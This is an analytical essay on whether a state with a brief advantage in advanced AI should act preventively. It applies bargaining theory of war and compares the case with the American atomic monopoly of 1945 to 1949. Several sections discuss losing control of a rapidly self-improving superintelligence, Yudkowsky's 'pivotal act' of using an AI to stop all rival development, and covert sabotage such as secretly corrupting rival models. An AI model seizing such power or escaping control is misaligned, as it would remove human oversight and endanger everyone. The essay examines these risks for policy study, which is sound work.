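*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two conditions for a decisive military advantage from superintelligence. Military capability would have to leap forward very quickly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. The AI would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from credibly threatening to retaliate.

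James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AI could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and that nobody could test it beforehand. The defender can add decoys, choose routes at random or hide submarines in a large lake. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

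Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds. Since he wrote, Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious software flaws, which makes an attack on a rival's military computers more plausible. But he expects that such an attack would disable a nuclear command system only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the rival's government.

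A leader could still make lasting gains, though far short of world domination. Fearon's example is Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The first country to use AI well in battle might similarly seize land from a state without nuclear weapons.

### How long it takes to turn a model into power

Fearon points out that an AI's brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions before an army could use it. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter in the same collection, assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb human-level AI. He did not expect such AI before the 2030s, which looks late after the progress of 2026, but his estimate of how long armies take to adapt does not depend on when the AI arrives.

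AI could also shorten the time militaries need to adapt. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that a century's worth of technological progress in ten years is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. If every step of military adoption sped up tenfold, a five-year programme would take six months, about as long as the American lead over China.

The lead would be worth more at that speed, but perhaps not enough. Five months at ten times the normal pace equals about four years of ordinary progress. To match the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, the leader would need a head start of two to three years, or a pace much faster than ten times normal.

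### Why a declining power might attack

War is expensive, so two states that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders fight anyway. One reason is that each side hides or exaggerates its strength. Another is a *commitment problem*, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep a settlement that both would prefer to war.

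An example with invented numbers shows how a shrinking lead creates a commitment problem. Suppose the leader would win a contest with its rival 70 percent of the time today, and its losses from acting would equal 15 percent of what is at stake. Acting is then worth 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 of the stake. In a few months the rival will have caught up, and the leader can expect only 0.50. The rival could promise to let the leader keep 0.60 permanently, and both would prefer that to a fight. But once the rival was equally strong it would demand half, and nobody could stop it. The leader knows this, so it acts now because 0.55 is better than 0.50.

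The leader in this example does not expect an attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In his reading of the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but with control of enough oil it could have bargained much harder.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let $M_R(t)$ and $M_L(t)$ be what the rival and the leader could each secure by fighting at time *t*, *B* the value of everything at stake, and δ the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. Peace breaks down if

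$$\delta M_R(t+1) - M_R(t) > B - [M_R(t) + M_L(t)]$$

The leader attacks if what the rival could take by force is about to grow by more than the two would together lose by fighting.

The condition is simpler if both sides are patient. If war destroys a share *d* of the stake, and waiting raises the rival's chance of winning by Δ, the leader attacks when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

In the example, the rival's chance rises from 30 to 50 percent, so Δ is 0.2 and the left side is 0.17, just above the 0.15 that war destroys. The decision is closer in Powell's version than in the first calculation. Fighting is worth 0.595 to the leader, because the damage reduces only what it wins. Waiting is worth 0.575, because a rival that also wants to avoid war will concede a little more than half.

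The speed at which the lead shrinks also matters. While the rival is weak, it can persuade the leader to wait by conceding a great deal. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a leader given the entire stake while it waited would keep the peace if its advantage had more than about a year left, but would attack if it had only five months left. Under this theory, a state might therefore fight to use an AI lead that lasts for months, which is the best theoretical support for the act-now argument.

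The amount of destruction matters even more:

| Share of the stake that war destroys | Loss in the leader's chance of winning needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | Over 5 percentage points |
| 15% | Over 18 points |
| 30% | Over 43 points |
| 50% | Over 100 points, which is impossible |

A nuclear war between the United States and China would presumably destroy far more than half of what they were competing for, so no loss of position could justify one. The argument for acting now therefore works only if the move does little damage, such as covert sabotage, or leaves the rival unable to respond.

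History gives the theory partial support. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not have credibly promised to go easy on Austria-Hungary later. But Fearon thinks this fear mainly made Berlin more willing to risk war and probably did not cause the war alone. He also notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let others make matching territorial gains. In AI, a rival could hand over chips or let them be inspected, but it could not give back an algorithm it had learned.

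Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a result by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that preventive wars require uncertainty about whether power is about to shift. If everyone could see a military build-up whose benefits came later, the threat of attack would deter it, and no war would follow. AI creates plenty of this uncertainty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellites can show how large a data centre is but not what runs inside it. Rendall and colleagues add that each side might expect to win because it did not know that hackers had already compromised its systems.

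### When the hurried system might ruin the prize

A small risk of disaster can make waiting better than acting. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the leader's rushed AI system fails so badly that victory is worthless. Acting is then worth 0.9 × 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.48, less than the 0.50 from waiting. The leader should wait if the chance of such a failure is above about 7 percent, or above about 3 percent in Powell's version.

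These figures hold only if ruin is no worse than losing and waiting is safe. If ruin would kill everyone, the leader should accept a much lower risk of it. If the rival's AI were just as dangerous, waiting would also carry a 10 percent risk of ruin and be worth only 0.45, so acting would again be better. The choice therefore depends on how much danger the leader adds by hurrying.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which self-interest favours building superintelligence. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If those outcomes are equally bad, building is the smaller risk. But the 20 percent depends partly on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes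 an opponent more likely to race, and that a country can influence its opponent through deterrence and cooperation.

The leader also has to consider the case where its rival would hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* compares building superintelligence alone with nobody building it. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, building alone is worse when the chance of losing control is above 10 percent. If losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50 percent. Above the threshold, each side holds back if it trusts the other to do the same, as in the RAND game when disaster is bad enough.

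### Acting to stop everyone else

A related argument comes from people who worry mainly about AI escaping human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on that danger, argued in a 2022 essay that other developers would soon match whoever first built an AI able to destroy the world. Even if the first developer was careful, one of the others would eventually make a fatal mistake, so the first would have to use its AI to stop everyone else from building one. Yudkowsky called this a *pivotal act*. His stock example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he meant this as a stand-in for something less outlandish.

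His reasoning is the act-now argument with a different goal. The leader has a short lead, after which anyone can cause a catastrophe. It wants to prevent that, so being ahead has no value in itself, and holding the lead a little longer helps only if the leader uses the time.

The safety researcher Andrew Critch objected the same year that planning such an act is dangerous. A company that intends to impose its will on the world by force gives other developers and governments a reason to fear it, and they may race harder or try to stop it. Critch also argued that the world could become safe without one group acting alone. For example, a developer could show governments convincing evidence of the danger and leave regulation to them.

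Yudkowsky himself thought that any act weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop the other developers. An AI able to disable the world's chips could also do many things its makers did not want. The leader would have to trust it with enormous power after a few months of testing, which the last section suggested is probably too little time to make much stronger AI safe. If the leader could solve that problem in time, it might share the solution instead of acting alone, and the other developers would be less dangerous.

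Critch's objection is strongest before the leader has built the AI, because rivals then have time to react to the plan. It is weaker once the leader has a system that could act immediately. But a company cannot easily prepare for such an act without its staff, its government or a foreign intelligence service finding out.

### Threatening sabotage

Rivals may also attack first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) contrast their proposal with both the pivotal act and a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. They expect major powers to deter each other from destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States can already disrupt AI projects with cyberattacks and other interference, so a state that bid for dominance could expect its project to fail.

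*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate. A state might begin with hacking or with secretly corrupting a model, and end by destroying data centres or chip factories. Precedents include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. The threat keeps the peace only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it.

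It is unclear whether either side can see enough of what the other is doing. A large training centre is hard to hide, but an unreleased model is not. A state that watched only for new buildings might miss a better algorithm or attack a harmless project.

Mueller points out that a threat to answer sabotage with equal sabotage would not deter a state that was already losing, because it would gladly accept damage to its own weaker project in exchange for damage to the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the other side might not believe the threat. A hidden attack would be even harder to deter, because the victim might not know whom to punish.

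The threat of sabotage might also make a leader hurry. Tan argues in his article for the Lowy Institute that a state close to deploying AGI is tempted to rush out an unsafe system. If so, a threat that begins only when the project is nearly complete could add to that temptation. A state would have less to gain by rushing if the threat applied from the project's early stages.

In the same collection as Mueller's chapter, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests a way to make such threats less alarming. Countries would first agree on safety and security standards, and a group of them would threaten action only against states that broke those standards. Developers would then know what would provoke an attack. Without a standard, any success by a rival could look like a reason to strike.

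Mueller notes that a state that had developed human-level AI might strike its competitors to preserve its advantage. In Powell's terms, a cyberattack is more attractive than a war because it destroys little. But hacking a data centre delays a rival without removing its engineers, its ideas or its ability to rebuild. The leader would have to keep attacking a rival that knew what to expect, risking escalation each time.

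### Does a visible rush defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman think the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals that understand this will see the leader's project as a threat to their survival. They can steal the work or attack the project, and if they steal it, the leader gains little. Better protection against theft makes an attack more likely, and security measures that gather the project in one place also make it easier to destroy.

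They consider three ways out. The rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing, and the leader would have no reason to hurry. The leader might hide its progress, but a project that large would show in its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or the rivals might think they could win, but that would take a race so close that the leader would have no time left for safety.

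They also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war. Players in a war game do not face real destruction, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do.

The argument probably overstates how readily a rival would attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest a rival might risk a limited strike, hoping to avoid nuclear retaliation. But Mueller thinks physically crippling the widely spread American AI industry would take more than a few small strikes, and American nuclear weapons would discourage a large one. China might not want to attack anyway. Mueller suggests it could let the United States build the technology first, steal what it needed and put it to better use. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

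A leader could also provoke its rivals without gaining the advantage it sought. Mueller stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. If Fearon is correct that superintelligence would not defeat nuclear deterrence, a rush for dominance would fail, but it could still frighten a rival into attacking. American executives have made this more likely by publishing their aims. Katzke and Futerman say that Amodei's hope of "robust military superiority" for democracies would give China a clear reason to worry.

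Winning the AI race might not protect what the leading country wanted to defend. The few people who controlled a decisive AI would have as large an advantage over their own country as over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could therefore end American democracy, particularly if haste and secrecy kept Congress and the public from overseeing the project.

They conclude that countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers restraint if the other will also show it. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The numbers only illustrate the ranking. Advocates of racing think that winning alone is worth more than shared restraint, and on that ranking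 a country would do better to race even if it trusted the other to hold back.

### The conditions

The act-now argument holds if all of these are true:

1. The leader can turn its AI into usable power before its rivals catch up.
2. The result will last after they have comparable AI, including any they steal.
3. The rivals would exploit their later strength, and no inspection or agreement could reliably stop them.
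4. The move destroys less than the leader would lose by waiting.
5. Hurrying adds very little risk of losing control of the AI.
6. The rivals cannot detect the move in time, or cannot stop it.

These conditions conflict. A leap large enough to last would probably need a lot of compute, which rivals can see, and would give them the strongest reason to interfere. A smaller step would be safer and less provocative, but rivals could soon copy it. More time for testing would reduce the risk of ruin but use up the lead.

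Self-improving AI is the most plausible way to satisfy them together, because a leader might gain years of progress in months using chips it already had. Even then, the leader would have to control a system that was changing faster than people could study it. Katzke and Futerman argue that humans are most likely to lose control during such a rapid rise in ability.

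## What did the United States do with an atomic monopoly it expected to lose?

The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The monopoly lasted four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949, and American leaders knew it would end. They offered to give it up under international control and tried to buy up the world's uranium. After losing it, they began a huge military build-up. Some people urged them to threaten or attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb, and their case is the closest historical parallel to the act-now argument about AI.

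### A deadline nobody could date

Estimates of how long the monopoly would last varied widely. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the bomb project for the government, told the Secretary of War that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one about eight weeks later.

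Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes one explanation for this failure, from the historian Vince Houghton. During the war, Groves controlled all the intelligence work on the German bomb project, and that work went well. The later effort against the Soviet Union was less centralised.

Espionage also shortened the monopoly. Stalin started his bomb programme in 1943, drawing on what his spies had learned about the American one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* estimates that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, so spying probably saved them two or three years. They still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants, which is largely why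 they took four years to build a bomb from the stolen design.

Anyone who had planned to attack shortly before the CIA's date would have been almost four years too late.

### Who wanted to use it

The best-known advocate of using the monopoly was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War. In 1945 he proposed an American-led confederation that would control atomic weapons and press the Soviet Union to join. If it refused, he wrote, "a casus belli would not be difficult to find."

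In the letter *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell (1948) predicted that in a war the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe and send most of its educated people to labour camps, and that the Americans would eventually win. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote. Military strategists had advised him that the West should wait, because in a few years it would be stronger and the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb sixteen months after the letter.

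Scholars disagree about what to call Russell's position. The philosopher David Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell wanted a conditional threat meant to avoid war. Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell did publicly support a form of preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. The difference is small in practice, because Russell wrote in his letter that he did not think the Soviet Union would give in without a war. When the BBC asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996).

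Some American officers and officials held similar views. General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, taught that an enemy who builds a force to destroy the United States has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force first is self-defence. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that the Air Force chief of staff removed Anderson in 1950 after he recommended preventive war in an interview. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that August that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned the remark. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life*, the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

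Anderson's interview and Matthews's speech were the most public American calls to exploit the monopoly. They came about a year after the Soviet test ended it, though the United States was still far ahead in bombs.

### What Washington tried instead

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which all atomic weapons would be destroyed and an international authority would run the world's nuclear industry. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950, described such openness as incompatible with the Soviet system as it then was.

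The plan was also less generous than it sounded. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, points out that only the Americans knew from experience how to build a bomb. If the agreement had collapsed, they would probably have won the race to rebuild. That gave Stalin, who was determined to have his own bomb, little reason to sign.

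Washington also tried to buy control of the known sources of uranium. The effort failed because the Soviet Union had uranium on its own territory and in Czechoslovakia.

The monopoly did not prevent Soviet challenges either. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, and the Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey (2019) argues that fear of the bomb still made Stalin cautious. Soviet forces never seriously interfered with the airlift, although they could easily have jammed its radar, and Stalin accepted defeat instead of escalating. Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a possible American atomic response during the crisis itself.

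By 1950 American officials expected the Soviet Union to be able to seriously damage the United States by 1954. *NSC 68* compared four responses: continuing as before, withdrawing from Europe and Asia, going to war, and quickly building up military and economic strength. It recommended the build-up, which would postpone the danger date. The remaining American superiority would discourage Soviet attacks in the meantime.

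Paul Nitze, who led the team that wrote the paper, thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, according to the chapter "NSC-68" in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. President Truman approved the build-up after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the defence budget roughly tripled.

So when the monopoly ended, the American response was closer to the keep-moving argument than to the act-now argument. Truman had also ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, partly because he feared that the Soviet Union would get one first. The Americans tested their first hydrogen device in November 1952. Soviet scientists tested a less powerful one nine months later and a comparable design in 1955. By hurrying, the United States gained another lead, but a shorter one than the first.

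### Why there was no attack

The United States had very few bombs for most of the monopoly. Avey gives these figures:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 American aircraft could carry atomic bombs, and these aircraft had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 the assembly teams together could prepare two bombs a day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. General Curtis LeMay, who took over the bomber force late that year, ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit the target. Half the simulated bombs would have landed almost two miles or more from it.

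The Soviet Union could have responded by invading Western Europe. It had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and well over a hundred more at home, while in March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten. An American policy paper of November 1948 estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. American war plans assumed a retreat followed by a long bombing campaign and eventually a ground war.

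The armed forces doubted that bombing alone would win a war. In May 1949 a military committee found that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might make the Soviet people more willing to fight. *NSC 68* similarly concluded that an atomic attack would neither force the Soviet government to surrender nor keep its armies out of Western Europe. A war in which the United States lost its main allies would have destroyed much of what the war was meant to protect, which makes preventive war a bad choice even for a declining power.

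*NSC 68* gave the moral objection equal weight. It said a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people abroad would doubt that the war was just, which would make a stable peace harder to build afterwards. Winning would also do little to settle the contest between the two political systems. The paper did allow the United States to strike first if a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin.

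The Maryland report considers the moral objection the most important. It argues that the practical obstacles were partly the government's own choice, since a government that intended to attack would have built more bombs and kept a larger army. The report adds that Japan had surrendered after two bombs. But Japan was already close to defeat and had no army that could seize Western Europe. The moral objection may better explain why the United States never prepared for preventive war, while its military weakness may better explain why it could not have started one at short notice.

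### How seriously leaders considered it

In his book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester asks why the United States neither threatened nor attacked the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the book, explains Quester's answer that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Quester finds that few people publicly advocated a preventive war. He also doubts that one would have solved the problem of nuclear weapons for good, because the Soviet Union could have tried again to build them, and so could other countries.

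In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that worry about the shifting nuclear balance strongly influenced American strategy between 1949 and 1954. In his account, Washington avoided a wider war while its forces were weak and became more willing to risk one after the build-up had made them strong. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately asked whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954, however, official policy had again ruled out preventive war.

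Gentile finds evidence of serious interest even before the Soviet test. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific recommended that American forces be ready to attack before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, sent Truman the report and bracketed the paragraphs containing this recommendation for him to consider. They called it a political decision and did not argue against it. Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

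This shows that the idea reached the president, but not that he was close to accepting it. The proposal also dealt mainly with an enemy preparing to attack, whereas a war to keep the monopoly would have meant attacking a country that could not yet build a bomb. The strategist Bernard Brodie later judged that preventive war had been a "live issue" for a small but earnest minority, which fits the evidence well.

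Quester and Trachtenberg also disagree less than they seem to, because Quester writes mainly about the monopoly and Trachtenberg about the five years after it. American power relative to the Soviet Union was in some ways greater in the later period. The United States was least able to attack during its monopoly, when nobody could retaliate with atomic weapons. By June 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way flights.

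### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the United States in 1945, an AI leader could have a technology before it can use it on a large scale. The United States had the bomb but needed several more years to build enough bombs and aircraft for a large war. AI models need chips to be useful on a large scale. A Chinese company that matched the best American model would not end the American advantage in chips, just as the Soviet test did not end American superiority in bombs.

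The failure of the Baruch Plan is another reason to seek an agreement early. *NSC 68* noted that by 1950 Soviet scientists could resume making bombs more quickly than before if they broke an agreement, and that the amount of material they might hide was growing. An AI agreement would probably have the same problem, because a rival that has trained a dangerous model can keep a secret copy.

The atomic monopoly also differs from the AI lead in large ways. A government owned the atomic bombs, and Truman kept them out of military custody in peacetime. Competing companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them around the world, so the US government would need the companies' cooperation, or control over the companies, to use an American lead for a single purpose. The companies also lose income when they hold a model back, a loss the government did not face when it kept its bombs in storage.

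The atomic lead was easier to see as well. Only the United States had bombs, and its aircraft detected radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days. No such signal would reveal that a rival had secretly matched the best American model. The AI lead is also months long instead of years, and analysts still disagree about its size.

Copying software is far easier than copying a bomb. The Soviet Union had a stolen design and still needed years to build the plants, whereas stolen model weights would run immediately on chips the thief already owned.

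The moral restraint that Quester emphasises might also be weaker in an AI race. Preventive war in the 1940s would have meant killing huge numbers of people in Soviet cities, while a cyberattack on a rival's data centres might kill nobody and so would be easier to order. But China, unlike the Soviet Union before 1949, already has nuclear weapons and could retaliate with them.
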